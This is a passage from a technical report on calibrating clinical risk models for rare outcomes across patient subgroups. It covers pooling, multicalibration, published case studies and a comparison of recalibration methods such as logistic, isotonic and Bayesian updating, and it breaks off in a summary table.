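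If none of 300 patients has the condition, the upper 95% confidence limit for the risk is about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of patients). Finding no cases therefore doesn't show that a predicted risk of 1% is too high. If that prediction were correct, about 5% of groups this size would still have no cases. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 patients with no cases.

### Borrowing from the other groups

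Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each group separately and giving all groups the same estimate. It pulls each group's estimate towards the overall result, and pulls harder when the group has fewer events. If the overall O:E ratio is 1, a simple version is

pooled O:E = (observed events + k) / (expected events + k)

The constant k works like k extra events that the model predicted correctly. Analysts estimate k from the data, and it is large if the groups' ratios vary little beyond what chance would produce. A k of 10 means that most groups' true ratios lie between about 0.5 and 1.7.

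| Group | Observed events | Expected events | O:E alone | Pooled O:E, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 1.83 |
| Small | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| Small, no events | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.77 |

*Hospital Quality Risk Standardization via Approximate Balancing Weights* (2020) applies the same idea to hospitals' complication rates. It treats each hospital's true rate as a draw from one common distribution, and each estimate as that true rate plus a chance error of known size.

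The main assumption is that the groups share a common distribution, which is reasonable if nothing known in advance sets one group apart. But if the small group in the table carries a gene variant that doubles its risk, pooling hides most of the error. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes variants of pooling that borrow less when groups differ a lot, or borrow only within clusters of similar groups. With a handful of events per group, though, it is hard to tell from the data which groups are similar. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) adds that pooling does not correct confounding or a wrongly specified model, and that an estimate based on sparse data remains uncertain after pooling.

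Most of the evidence for pooling comes from estimates of treatment effects. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) notes that separate estimates can exaggerate the differences between small groups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical phase III trials that pooled estimates can predict better than standard ones. The statistical problem is the same for calibration, although the second paper doesn't recommend any particular use of pooling for it.

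### How multicalibration works

Partial pooling improves the estimate of a group's error but doesn't change the model. Multicalibration changes the predictions until they are calibrated in many groups at once, including groups that overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it with an algorithm that works roughly as follows:

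1. The developer chooses the groups, a tolerance α for the largest acceptable error and a minimum group size γ, and divides the predictions into bins.
2. For each bin within each group, the algorithm compares the average prediction with the observed frequency. It skips bins that contain too small a share of the group.
3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, the algorithm adds the gap to every prediction in that bin and group.
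4. It checks all the groups again, because a correction for women also changes the predictions for women over 75. It stops when no gap exceeds the tolerance.

For example, women with predictions between 10% and 20% might have an average prediction of 15% and an observed frequency of 18%. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the algorithm adds 3 points to each of their predictions.

The multicalibration process has to end because every correction reduces the squared error between the predictions and the true risks by at least a minimum amount. For the same reason, multicalibration barely reduces overall accuracy, if at all. The original algorithm starts by predicting a 50% risk for everyone, but a developer can start from an existing model instead.

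These guarantees require accurate estimates of the observed frequencies. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of patients grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Halving the tolerance multiplies this number by 45. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a minimum group size of 0.1% of the sample, the denominator alone makes it about 3 quadrillion. This is a worst-case bound with an unspecified constant, and far fewer patients may be enough in practice. But the theory guarantees nothing at those settings with a realistic sample, so developers have to check the corrected model on new patients.

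Some versions of multicalibration give small groups less protection. The algorithm in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) multiplies the squared error by the share of patients affected, so an error of 20 percentage points in 0.1% of patients counts the same as an error of 2 points in 10% of them.

### Multicalibration for emergency admissions

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested multicalibration on 160,016 visits to an adult emergency department and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital, both in Boston. The models predicted whether doctors would admit the patient, which happened in 29.5% of the adult department's visits and 16.3% of the children's hospital's, so admission was not rare at either site. The researchers set the tolerance to 0.01 and the minimum group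 size to 0.1% of the sample. They repeated the analysis on 100 random splits, each using half of the visits for training and half for testing.

They compared correcting for ethnicity and gender separately with correcting for their combinations, such as Asian men. In the adult department, the average ECE across the combined groups was 0.083 without correction, 0.074 with separate corrections and 0.065 with combined ones. At the children's hospital, the corresponding figures were 0.111, 0.086 and 0.080. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.01.

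These groups had significantly lower errors when the correction used combinations:

| Group | ECE, separate corrections | ECE, combined corrections |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native men | 0.119 | 0.097 |
| Asian men | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Hispanic or Latino women | 0.104 | 0.088 |
| Black women | 0.102 | 0.089 |
| White Hispanic or Latino female patients, children's hospital | 0.088 | 0.076 |

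The correction helped, but the remaining errors are far above the tolerance of 0.01. Part of the error in the smallest group, American Indian or Alaska Native men, may be due to its small size. The group accounted for 0.1% of adult visits, or about 80 in each test half. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 in a group that small. Chance can't explain the error for Black women, who made thousands of visits. A tolerance set during training therefore doesn't guarantee that the error will be that low in new patients.

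### What the cutoff does when a condition is rare

If the minimum group size is 0.1%, the algorithm never checks patients with a disease that affects 1 in 2,000 as a group, because they make up only 0.05% of the sample. This affects them when they need a prediction about something other than the disease, such as admission. The algorithm still corrects their predictions as members of larger groups, but those corrections reflect errors in other patients' predictions.

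The second problem arises when the predicted outcome is itself rare, because the cutoff is a minimum number of patients, while the precision of the observed frequency depends on the number of events. In the adult department, a group of the minimum size had about 80 training visits and would include about 24 admissions at the overall rate. If the outcome had affected 1% of patients, the same group would have included fewer than one case on average. Even if the model correctly gives all 80 patients a risk of 1%, two or more cases will occur by chance in about one such group in five. The observed frequency is then at least 2.5%, the gap exceeds the tolerance, and the algorithm raises the predicted risk for everyone in the group to 2.5% or more.

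A tolerance of 0.01 is too lax for low risks. If a model predicts 0.1% for a group whose true risk is 1%, the gap of 0.9 percentage points is within the tolerance, so the algorithm does not correct a tenfold error. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) describes a proportional version, proposed by La Cava and colleagues in 2023, that divides errors by the predicted risk, so a 0.9-point error counts far more at 0.1% than at 50%. This version would detect the tenfold error, but estimating a proportional error to within 10% takes about 400 events in each group.

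Wide bins can also cause problems. If bins are 10 percentage points wide, nearly all predictions for a rare condition fall into the lowest one. Adding half a percentage point to every prediction in that bin changes 5% to 5.5%, which hardly matters, but it also changes 0.01% to 0.51%. Using narrower bins at low risks, or making corrections on the log-odds scale, would avoid this. Requiring a minimum number of expected events would also be safer than requiring a minimum share of patients.

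### Suicide among veterans

*High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* (Dhaubhadel, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) reports subgroup results for a rare outcome, suicide within two years, which it predicts with a model that combines seven others. In the main cohort, 2,812 veterans died by suicide, or about 0.07%. The researchers kept only a quarter of the veterans without the outcome, which raised the event fraction to 0.27%. The calibration curves refer to this reduced sample, so anyone using the probabilities in the full population would first have to divide the odds by about four.

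The researchers drew separate curves by age, sex, race, diagnosis and use of health care, and describe calibration as good across these groups. They also built a second model for a broader outcome that included suicide attempts and overdoses. Among veterans who used little health care and had a predicted risk of around 30%, the observed risk was about 10 percentage points higher. Among those with at most one recorded diagnosis, recorded events did not rise with predicted risk. The researchers suggest that attempts and overdoses in this group are unlikely to be recorded, in which case the curve is a poor measure of the model's calibration.

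This evidence is weaker than the size of the cohort suggests. The model's final step was a logistic regression fitted to the same cohort without cross-validation, which guarantees good average calibration in that cohort. The main results are also presented as curves, without an O:E ratio and interval for each group.

Calibration in the high-risk tail is even harder to check. The 0.1% of veterans with the highest predicted risks included only 29 suicides, which gives an interval of 0.69 to 1.44 around an O:E ratio of 1. If those suicides were divided evenly among four groups, each group would have about seven, and the interval would widen to 0.48 to 2.10. Even 4.2 million patients are too few to show whether the highest predictions are equally accurate for different groups.

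### Malnutrition in hospital patients

MUST-Plus is a random forest that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York use to find malnourished patients. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) recalibrated it using data from 49,652 patients and tested the result on 17,278 later ones. About 24% were malnourished, so this outcome was common.

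| Group | Intercept before | Slope before | Intercept after | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | −1.07 | 1.43 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| White patients | −1.17 | 1.29 | −0.15 | 0.82 |
| Men | −0.88 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Women | −1.49 | 1.42 | −0.11 | 0.91 |

The original model overestimated risk in every group, most of all in women. Its intercepts differed significantly between men and women and between Black and White patients after a Bonferroni correction. (In the paper's methods section, an intercept above 0 means overestimation, but the results use the usual, opposite convention.) The "after" columns show the results of logistic recalibration, which re-estimates both the intercept and the slope.

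The study by Liou and colleagues is poor evidence that a shared correction is enough, although its results seem to show that it is. Liou and colleagues describe a single recalibration on all patients, but their figures don't fit that description. They also tried adding only a constant to the log-odds. A shared constant raises every group's intercept by the same amount, but the intercept rose by 1.27 in men and 1.89 in women. Either each group received its own constant or the figures before and after recalibration come from different patients.

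Recalibration also reduced the model's sensitivity from 75% to 35%, and to 27% in women. It lowered the predicted risks, but the cutoffs for a positive result, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.58 across the hospitals, had been chosen for the old predictions. A hospital that recalibrates a model therefore has to choose its cutoffs again.

### Heart disease in people who use stimulants

Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, fitted a logistic regression to data from 6,940 adults. Within three years, 29.6% had heart disease, a stroke or heart failure, so the outcome was again common. The ratio of observed to expected events was 1.00 for Black patients, White patients, women and men, which the researchers interpret as support for the model's fairness.

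Those ratios were almost inevitable because the model includes sex and Black race as predictors, and the researchers tested the groups on the same data they used to fit it. In that data, an unpenalized logistic regression always predicts as many events as actually occurred in any group marked by one of its yes-or-no predictors. Most of the patients who were not Black were White, so the ratio for White patients also had to be close to 1. Testing the model on new patients would show whether it is calibrated in these groups.

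The results by drug are more informative because the model has no separate predictor for people who used both drugs. Among these 261 patients, more events occurred than predicted (O:E ratio 1.21), but the interval included 1. If the outcome had affected 1% of patients, a group of this size would have had two or three events.

### Should each group get its own correction?

Groups may need separate corrections because a shared one can't remove a difference between them. If the intercepts are −1.5 in women and −0.9 in men, subtracting 1.2 from everyone's predicted log-odds changes the intercepts to −0.3 and 0.3. The predictions are then right on average, but the model still overestimates risk in women and now underestimates it in men.

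*Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* reports that applying a single Platt scaling to all patients improved overall calibration but increased the calibration differences between groups. However, it expresses those differences as ratios of ECEs, which can move further from 1 even when every group's calibration improves. For example, if two groups' ECEs fall from 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.03 and 0.01, their ratio rises from 1.25 to 3.

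Some researchers adjust for subgroups. In a lung cancer study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* re-estimates only the intercept for each hospital, which requires fewer events than also re-estimating the slope. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* goes further and uses race-specific algorithms.

Race is the most disputed case. The American Heart Association leaves it out of the PREVENT equations because readers might take it to imply a biological cause. Harris and colleagues keep it, and argue that without it the model would underestimate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. That figure is probably too high, because refitting the model without race would raise everyone's predictions and offset part of the underestimate. The interval for the effect of race was also compatible with no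 effect. The event rate was 15 percentage points higher in Black patients than in White patients, but age and the other predictors accounted for most of the difference.

There are also reasons not to correct each group separately. A correction based on three events is noisy and can easily make predictions worse. The recorded outcome may also be biased. The care-management algorithm was approximately calibrated for costs in both Black and White patients, but Black patients had lower costs at the same level of illness, so the algorithm understated their needs. Recalibrating it to costs by race would not have helped. Recalibrating to recorded diagnoses would not help either if doctors miss more cases of a rare disease in one group.

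Modenesi and colleagues point out that a gap between groups can also have two causes. One group may include more of the patients for whom the model is wrong regardless of group, and the remedy is then to fix the model for all such patients. Or the model may make different errors for otherwise similar members of the two groups, in which case a group-specific correction makes more sense. They found both causes in the care-management data. The model underpredicted illness among the sickest patients in both groups, and Black patients were overrepresented among them. A gap between the groups also remained among these sickest patients.

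A sensible approach is to look first for an error shared by all similar patients, and to add a group-specific intercept only if a difference remains and the group has enough reliably recorded events. For a rare condition, few groups will have enough such events, so a partially pooled intercept is safer than a separate one.

### Equal calibration and equal error rates

A model can be calibrated in every group and still be unfair in some senses. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that a model can achieve this calibration by giving every member of a group the group's average risk, which hides those at high risk. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) describes a similar problem in redlining, where a bank can use calibrated predictions to discriminate.

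Another common demand is that a model have the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every group. When the condition is more common in some groups than in others, an imperfect model generally can't meet this demand and also be calibrated in each group. In the example below, there are two groups of 10,000 patients, and a perfectly calibrated model gives each patient a risk of either 1% or 20%. Doctors refer the patients at 20%.

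| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 20% risk | 1,000 | 100 |
| Patients at 1% risk | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Cases | 290 | 119 |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 8.2% | 0.8% |

The model misses most cases in group B because most of those cases occur in patients whose predictors indicate low risk. To reach the same sensitivity as in group A, doctors would have to refer about 6,200 more patients from group B to find 62 more cases. Alternatively, the developer could inflate group B's predicted risks, but they would then no longer be calibrated. Finding those cases without so many unnecessary referrals would require better predictors.

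Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use Tay-Sachs disease to argue that calibration is sometimes a better aim than equal error rates. The genetic disorder is rare in the general population but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Equalizing error rates across the two populations could mean understating the risk for Ashkenazi patients. Multicalibration instead requires accurate predictions in both populations, even if one then has a higher false positive rate.

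One proposed compromise keeps predictions calibrated in each group and equalizes one type of error across groups by withholding the model's information for randomly chosen patients. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* describes this as badly suited to health care, because it makes predictions less accurate and excludes some patients from them.

Lett and colleagues treated calibration and reducing missed admissions as separate tasks. A second method, which trained the models to miss fewer admissions in the worst-served groups, reduced the average share of missed admissions from 14.2% to 12.5% in the adult department and from 10.8% to 10.2% at the children's hospital. The researchers don't say which aim should take priority. If doctors decide by comparing a predicted risk with a treatment threshold, the case for putting calibration first is stronger, because an inflated or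 understated risk can lead directly to the wrong decision.

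## Choosing a recalibration method

Recalibration adjusts a finished model's probabilities using patient outcomes from the population where doctors will use the model. Most methods need only a list of predictions and outcomes, so a hospital can recalibrate even a commercial model whose workings it can't inspect. Critics worry that this makes it too easy to correct a model without asking why it was wrong.

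### The case against recalibrating by reflex

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to adjusting a model as soon as a validation study finds miscalibration. They imagine a Model X, developed at Hospital A, that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. The model is miscalibrated at Hospital B because pathologists at the two hospitals evaluate tumours differently. Hospital B detects the miscalibration and recalibrates the model, producing Model X*.

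Suppose Hospital B's pathologists also call milder tumours high-grade, so cancer returns in 10% of its high-grade patients, compared with 20% at Hospital A. Model X* therefore predicts 10%. If Hospital B then adopts Hospital A's grading, its high-grade patients will have a risk of 20%, but Model X* will still predict 10%. The original model, which was wrong for Hospital B before the change, would now be right. But if Hospital B's grading were the more common one and stayed in use, Model X* would be the better choice for most hospitals. Nobody can distinguish these situations from predictions and outcomes alone, so somebody has to ask the pathologists how they grade tumours.

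Swaminathan and colleagues collected published cases with several kinds of cause:

- **Changed care.** A model of heart disease and diabetes overestimated risk in a later Australian study, probably in part because more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs.
- **Different patients.** CHARGE-AF, a model for atrial fibrillation, came from community cohorts and underestimated risk at an academic hospital, which sees sicker patients.
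- **Different measurement.** A prostate cancer model came from a trial that asked every participant about family history. Clinics tended to record only striking histories, such as aggressive cancer in a young relative, so a recorded family history meant a higher risk there.

To solve the measurement problem, the clinics would have to record family history as the trial did, or the developers would have to re-estimate its coefficient. Adding a constant to every patient's log-odds would not solve the problem. If a predictor has lost its meaning altogether, the hospital should reject the model.

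The objection matters more for rare conditions, because few hospitals have enough cases to recalibrate a model themselves. Swaminathan and colleagues consider validation at each site impractical even for sepsis, since about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit and many of those units have fewer than five beds. Once researchers understand a cause, other hospitals can use that knowledge without collecting new data.

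However, doctors keep acting on wrong risks while someone investigates the cause of the miscalibration. Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2019 that poorly calibrated predictions can mislead doctors and harm patients. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) also reject automatic recalibration, but point out that the cause sometimes can't be removed. Swaminathan and colleagues concede that an investigation takes expertise and data that may not be available, and they don't oppose recalibration once someone has considered the causes.

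One compromise is to keep the model's ranking of patients but stop using its probabilities. *Development and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model*, a study of septic shock, recommends this for its own model until it is recalibrated locally. The model's predictions were too high in a second cohort (intercept −0.34) and probably too extreme (slope 0.83). But if doctors compare risks with a treatment threshold, the hospital has to correct the probabilities provisionally or withdraw them. A provisional correction seems defensible if the hospital records the suspected cause of the miscalibration and reviews the correction whenever its care or measurements change.

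Recalibration can also hide poor care. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe*, an article on cancer models, favours monitoring models and recalibrating them when necessary, but warns that local calibration can embed inequalities. If a hospital's patients die more often because their treatment is worse, a recalibrated model will present those deaths as expected.

### Intercept-only updating

The simplest correction adds one constant to every patient's log-odds:

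logit(new risk) = a + logit(old risk)

The analyst chooses the intercept, a, so that the expected number of cases equals the observed number. This changes the average risk but not the spread or the ranking.

In the example below, 21 of 1,000 patients have the condition, but the model predicted 42. The ten highest predictions differ slightly and average 60%. Two of those ten patients have the condition, and they happen to have the two highest predictions.

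| | 700 patients | 290 patients | 10 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 1% | 10% | about 60% |
| Observed frequency | 1% (7 cases) | 4.1% (12 cases) | 20% (2 cases) |
| Intercept only | 0.45% | 4.8% | 40% |
| Intercept and slope | 1.0% | 4.2% | 18% |
| Isotonic regression | 1.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% for eight, 100% for two |

Intercept-only updating multiplies everyone's odds by 0.45. This corrects the total, but the predictions for the top ten are still twice the observed frequency, and those for the 700 low-risk patients are now less than half of it. The original predictions were too extreme, and multiplying all the odds by the same constant doesn't fix that. Swaminathan and colleagues cite two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers had refitted the intercept.

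For a rare condition, the standard error of the constant is about 1/√(number of cases), or 0.2 with 25 cases and 0.1 with 100. Updating improves the predictions on average only if the model's true error is larger than this standard error. With 25 cases, updating a model that overpredicts by 10% (an error of about 0.1 in log-odds) would make its predictions worse on average.

### Logistic recalibration

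Logistic recalibration also adjusts the spread:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

A logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's log-odds estimates both numbers. This is Platt scaling applied to log-odds. For a model of a single condition, temperature scaling is the special case in which a is 0.

In the example, a is −1.74 and b is 0.63, which lowers the prediction for the top ten from 60% to 18%. But with only 21 cases, the estimate of the slope b is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.93. Slopes in that range would put the top ten's risk between 7% and 36% if the total is held at 21 cases.

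Re-estimating the slope is worthwhile only if it differs from 1 by more than its standard error. Here the standard error is 0.16, so a slope of 0.63 justifies the correction, but a slope of 0.9 would not. With 100 cases and the same spread of predictions, the standard error would be about 0.07. Logistic recalibration generally worked better than changing the intercept alone in the malnutrition study by Liou and colleagues, which had roughly 12,000 cases for recalibration and slopes well above 1.

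### Beta calibration

Beta calibration has three parameters, so the correction can bend:

logit(new risk) = c + a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted risk before recalibration. As *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) notes, setting a equal to b gives logistic recalibration. If a and b differ, low and high predictions can have different slopes.

When a condition is rare, the parameter b in beta calibration hardly changes most patients' recalibrated risks. It multiplies −ln(1 − p), which is 0.01 at a predicted risk of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 90%. The estimate of b therefore depends almost entirely on the few patients with high predictions. In the example, beta calibration would reproduce all three observed frequencies exactly, including the 20% that depends on two cases. It can correct an error confined to high predicted risks, but it needs perhaps 50 cases in that range to do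 so reliably.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction should never mean a lower risk. Among all non-decreasing functions m, it finds the one that minimizes

sum of (outcome − m(old risk))²

where the outcome is 1 for a case and 0 for anyone else. The algorithm sorts patients by predicted risk. Wherever a group has a lower observed frequency than the group below it, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their combined frequency. The result is a staircase.

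In the example, the two highest-ranked patients are both cases, so they form their own step at 100%. The other eight of the top ten include no cases, so the algorithm merges them with the 290 patients below, and all 298 receive 4.0%. A new patient's estimated risk would then jump from 4% to 100% if the original prediction rose by a few percentage points. If the two cases had instead ranked lowest of the ten, all ten would have received 20%.

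Such jumps are common when few patients have high predictions. If each of the ten has a true risk of 20%, the top-ranked patient will be a case in one out of five datasets, and isotonic regression will then assign a 100% risk to everyone with an equal or higher prediction. At the bottom of the scale, everyone ranked below the lowest-ranked case gets 0%. If the 700 low-risk patients all had different predictions, this would affect about 90 of them on average. The top patients can't get 0% unless the data contain no cases, because the algorithm merges them with the patients below.

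*Predicting 5-Year Mortality After Prosthetic Joint Infection* describes one safeguard, keeping the corrected risks between the lowest and highest frequencies observed in ten groups of patients. Centred isotonic regression instead plots each step's frequency at the average prediction of the patients in it and joins these points with straight lines. This removes most of the flat steps, but each point can still depend on a handful of patients. A reasonably precise estimate of a step's frequency takes about 50 cases, so isotonic regression needs roughly that many in every range of risk that affects treatment.

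### Splines

A spline is a smooth curve made by joining short polynomial pieces. Spline calibration chooses the curve S that minimizes

prediction loss + λ × ∫ S″(x)² dx

The second derivative S″ measures how sharply the curve bends, so a larger penalty weight λ gives a straighter curve. With enough data, a spline can fit patterns of miscalibration that neither logistic recalibration nor beta calibration can describe. For a rare condition, most predictions are low, so the penalty largely determines the curve among high predictions. A spline avoids the jumps of isotonic regression, but it still needs cases among the high predictions to estimate those risks accurately.

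### Venn-Abers intervals

Venn-Abers calibration uses isotonic regression to produce two probabilities for each new patient. It adds the patient to the calibration data as a non-case and refits the regression to get p₀, then does the same with the patient as a case to get p₁. The method guarantees that the probability fitted with the patient's actual outcome is calibrated, but that outcome is unknown at the time of prediction. A wide gap between p₀ and p₁ shows that few similar patients were available.

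Suppose a new patient has a higher prediction than anyone in the example. Adding the patient as a non-case puts them in a group of three with the two top-ranked cases, so p₀ is 67%. Adding them as a case gives a p₁ of 100%, so the interval runs from 67% to 100%. If the two cases had been the lowest-ranked of the ten, the interval would have run from 18% to 100%, and a doctor could have seen from its width that the estimate was very uncertain.

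Software often combines the two numbers into one:

p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

This removes the warning and can inflate high risks. If a patient's prediction is higher than every prediction in the calibration data, p₁ is 100%, so the combined risk is at least 50%, no matter how rare the condition is. In the example, the combined risk would be 75%, or 55% if the cases had ranked lowest.

### Bayesian updating

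Bayesian updating uses the same formula as logistic recalibration but starts from a prior that describes which corrections are plausible. A typical prior centres the intercept on 0 and the slope on 1, so the model stays unchanged without new data. The prior matters less as the number of cases grows.

Suppose a model with low predicted risks expected 20 cases and 8 occurred. Intercept-only updating would multiply the odds by about 0.4, or add −0.92 to the log-odds, with a standard error of 0.35. If the prior for the intercept has a standard deviation of 0.5, the update keeps this fraction of the estimated correction:

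prior variance / (prior variance + squared standard error) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125) = 2/3

The intercept becomes −0.61, which multiplies the odds by 0.54. Partial pooling across subgroups makes the same compromise. A prior for the slope with a standard deviation of 0.2 would similarly move the example's estimate from 0.63 to about 0.77.

Bayesian recalibration has no minimum number of cases, but with very few the result mostly reflects the prior. Analysts can base the prior on how much similar models needed correcting at other hospitals. If the developers fitted the model to few cases, a prior centred on a calibration slope of 1 is too optimistic, and a bootstrap estimate of the slope from the original data is a better centre.

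### Accuracy near the treatment threshold

Standard logistic recalibration is fitted to all patients. If a rare condition has a treatment threshold of 10%, most of the data come from patients whose risk is far below it. Mishra and colleagues prove that, among corrections that preserve the ranking of patients, net benefit is highest when the model is calibrated at the threshold, because errors elsewhere don't affect who gets treated. The researchers therefore propose two ways to estimate the intercept and slope.

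Weighted recalibration gives each patient a weight of

exp(−(observed risk − threshold)² / λ)

The observed risk comes from a smoothed calibration curve. A small λ concentrates the fit on patients near the threshold, while a large λ weights all patients about equally. λ is chosen by cross-validation. Another version gives full weight to patients whose risk falls within a range around the threshold and less weight to the rest.

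Constrained recalibration first estimates the highest net benefit that any correction could achieve. It does this by testing every possible cutoff on the original score while keeping the relative harm of a false positive fixed. It then selects the intercept and slope that best fit all patients, from those pairs whose net benefit is within one standard error of that maximum.

Mishra and colleagues tested both methods in simulations with a threshold of 30%. The table shows standardized net benefit, which is net benefit divided by the event fraction, so a perfect model scores 1.

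| Error in the original model | Patients used to recalibrate | Original | Standard | Weighted | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low near the threshold, too high elsewhere | 500 | 0.430 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.458 |
| Too low near the threshold, too high elsewhere | 5,000 | 0.430 | 0.455 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| Too high everywhere | 500 | 0.282 | 0.417 | 0.418 | 0.417 |
| Too high everywhere | 5,000 | 0.282 | 0.413 | 0.421 | 0.435 |

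The new methods helped most when the error near the threshold differed from the error elsewhere and the sample was large. With 500 patients, cross-validation usually produced nearly equal weights, so weighted recalibration gave almost the same result as the standard method.

They also recalibrated an American cardiovascular risk score for 538 Black men. About 38 of the men (7.1%) had an event within ten years, while the score predicted 12.5% on average. The treatment threshold was 7.5%. The original score had a standardized net benefit of 0.175. After a correction for fitting and testing on the same men, the net benefit was 0.165 with standard recalibration, 0.211 with constrained and 0.295 with weighted. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because the intervals overlap heavily (−0.08 to 0.41 for standard, 0.01 to 0.58 for weighted). In the full cohort of 4,830 people, standard recalibration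 already gave close to the maximum net benefit.

Weighting worsens calibration in the high-risk tail. With the fitted parameters, standard recalibration lowers an original prediction of 40% to 22%, while weighted recalibration lowers it only to 39%. The patient would be treated either way, so net benefit is unaffected, but a patient who is told 39% might be badly misled. Weighted recalibration therefore suits a yes-or-no decision at a fixed threshold better than a discussion of individual risk.

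### Comparisons on medical data

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) compared simple updates with refitting the whole model. They built a score from 14 answers in a 2015 survey of American high school students and applied it to four later surveys, in which 7% to 10% of students reported a suicide attempt in the past year. The score still ranked students well, and its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

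In each survey, Ma and colleagues updated the score with between 250 and 4,000 records and tested it on other students, repeating this 50 times. They counted a result as closely calibrated if the intercept was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.9 and 1.1. The ranges cover the four surveys:

| Method, using 1,000 records (79–114 attempts) | Closely calibrated |
|---|---|
| Intercept only | 76–88% |
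| Intercept and slope | 66–84% |
| Refitting the whole model | 22–70% |

With 2,000 records, including 157 to 225 attempts, intercept-only updating succeeded in 92% to 100% of repetitions. With 250 records, including about 19 to 27 attempts, refitting lowered the AUROC by around 0.04 and did worse than intercept-only updating every time. In the 2021 survey, where the score was already well calibrated, updating mainly added random variation. These results favour intercept-only updating partly because the score had no slope error to correct.

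In simulations with known true risks, Ebrahim also recalibrated the penalized regression and the three pretrained networks, using local samples of 100 or 500 patients. Isotonic regression did worst with both sample sizes. The other results depended on how much data had gone into the original model:

- At an event fraction of 3%, recalibrating a regression developed on 200 patients (about 6 cases) with 500 new ones (about 15 cases) reduced its average error from 1.9 to 0.8 percentage points.
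- At an event fraction of 10%, recalibrating a network that had used 500 patients (about 50 cases) with 100 new ones (about 10 cases) increased its average error from 1.5 to 3.5 points.
- For the regression and two of the networks, recalibrating with 500 new patients after development on 3,000 increased the error by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

In these examples, recalibration helped when the new data contained more cases than the development data and did harm when the new data contained fewer. This pattern applies only if both datasets come from the same population. When Ebrahim moved models between groups of sepsis patients with death rates of 4.9% and 19%, logistic recalibration on 500 local patients reduced the average error from 12–14 points to about 3.

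Ebrahim recommends at least 500 local patients for logistic recalibration. For rare conditions, that minimum should be judged by how many cases it would include. At an event fraction of 1%, 500 patients would include about five cases, and at 0.1% there is a 61% chance that they would include none.

Other clinical comparisons of isotonic regression with Platt scaling mostly concern small samples or more common outcomes. In *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*, Platt scaling brought the calibration slopes of three tree-based models to between 0.94 and 1.02. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE further but lowered two of the slopes to 0.48 and 0.41, making high predictions far too high. In *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics for differentiating tumor positive disease*, isotonic regression had a slightly better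 Brier score than Platt scaling (0.127 against 0.132) but a much worse log loss (0.611 against 0.407). A few confident errors could explain this, because log loss penalizes wrong predictions near 0% or 100% far more heavily than the Brier score does.

*The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma* reports the opposite. With 1,638 children for recalibration, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of an XGBoost model from 0.0145 to 0.0123, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.0238. The model was already nearly calibrated, with a slope of 0.973, so Platt scaling on its log-odds should have changed little. One likely explanation is that the software applied Platt scaling to probabilities instead.

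That difference also appears in the largest comparison, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which tested recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, most of them not medical. For yes-or-no outcomes, the best methods were Platt scaling on log-odds, beta calibration and a similar three-parameter method that adds the square of the log-odds, followed by splines. In the largest set of experiments, even the best methods only slightly outperformed leaving the model alone, so recalibration is not always worth doing. In the same set, Platt scaling on probabilities made predictions worse on average, as did methods that sort predictions into bins. Berta and colleagues warn that binning methods look good when judged by the ECE, which also uses bins.

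### Matching the method to the data

The table below combines these results with the standard errors given earlier. Its boundaries are approximate and refer to the number of cases with reliable outcomes, not the number of patients.

| Cases available | Risks too high or too low, slope near 1 | Predictions too extreme or too moderate | Error mainly in the high-risk tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Bayesian update of the intercept | Bayesian update of intercept and slope | Use only the ranking and collect more cases |
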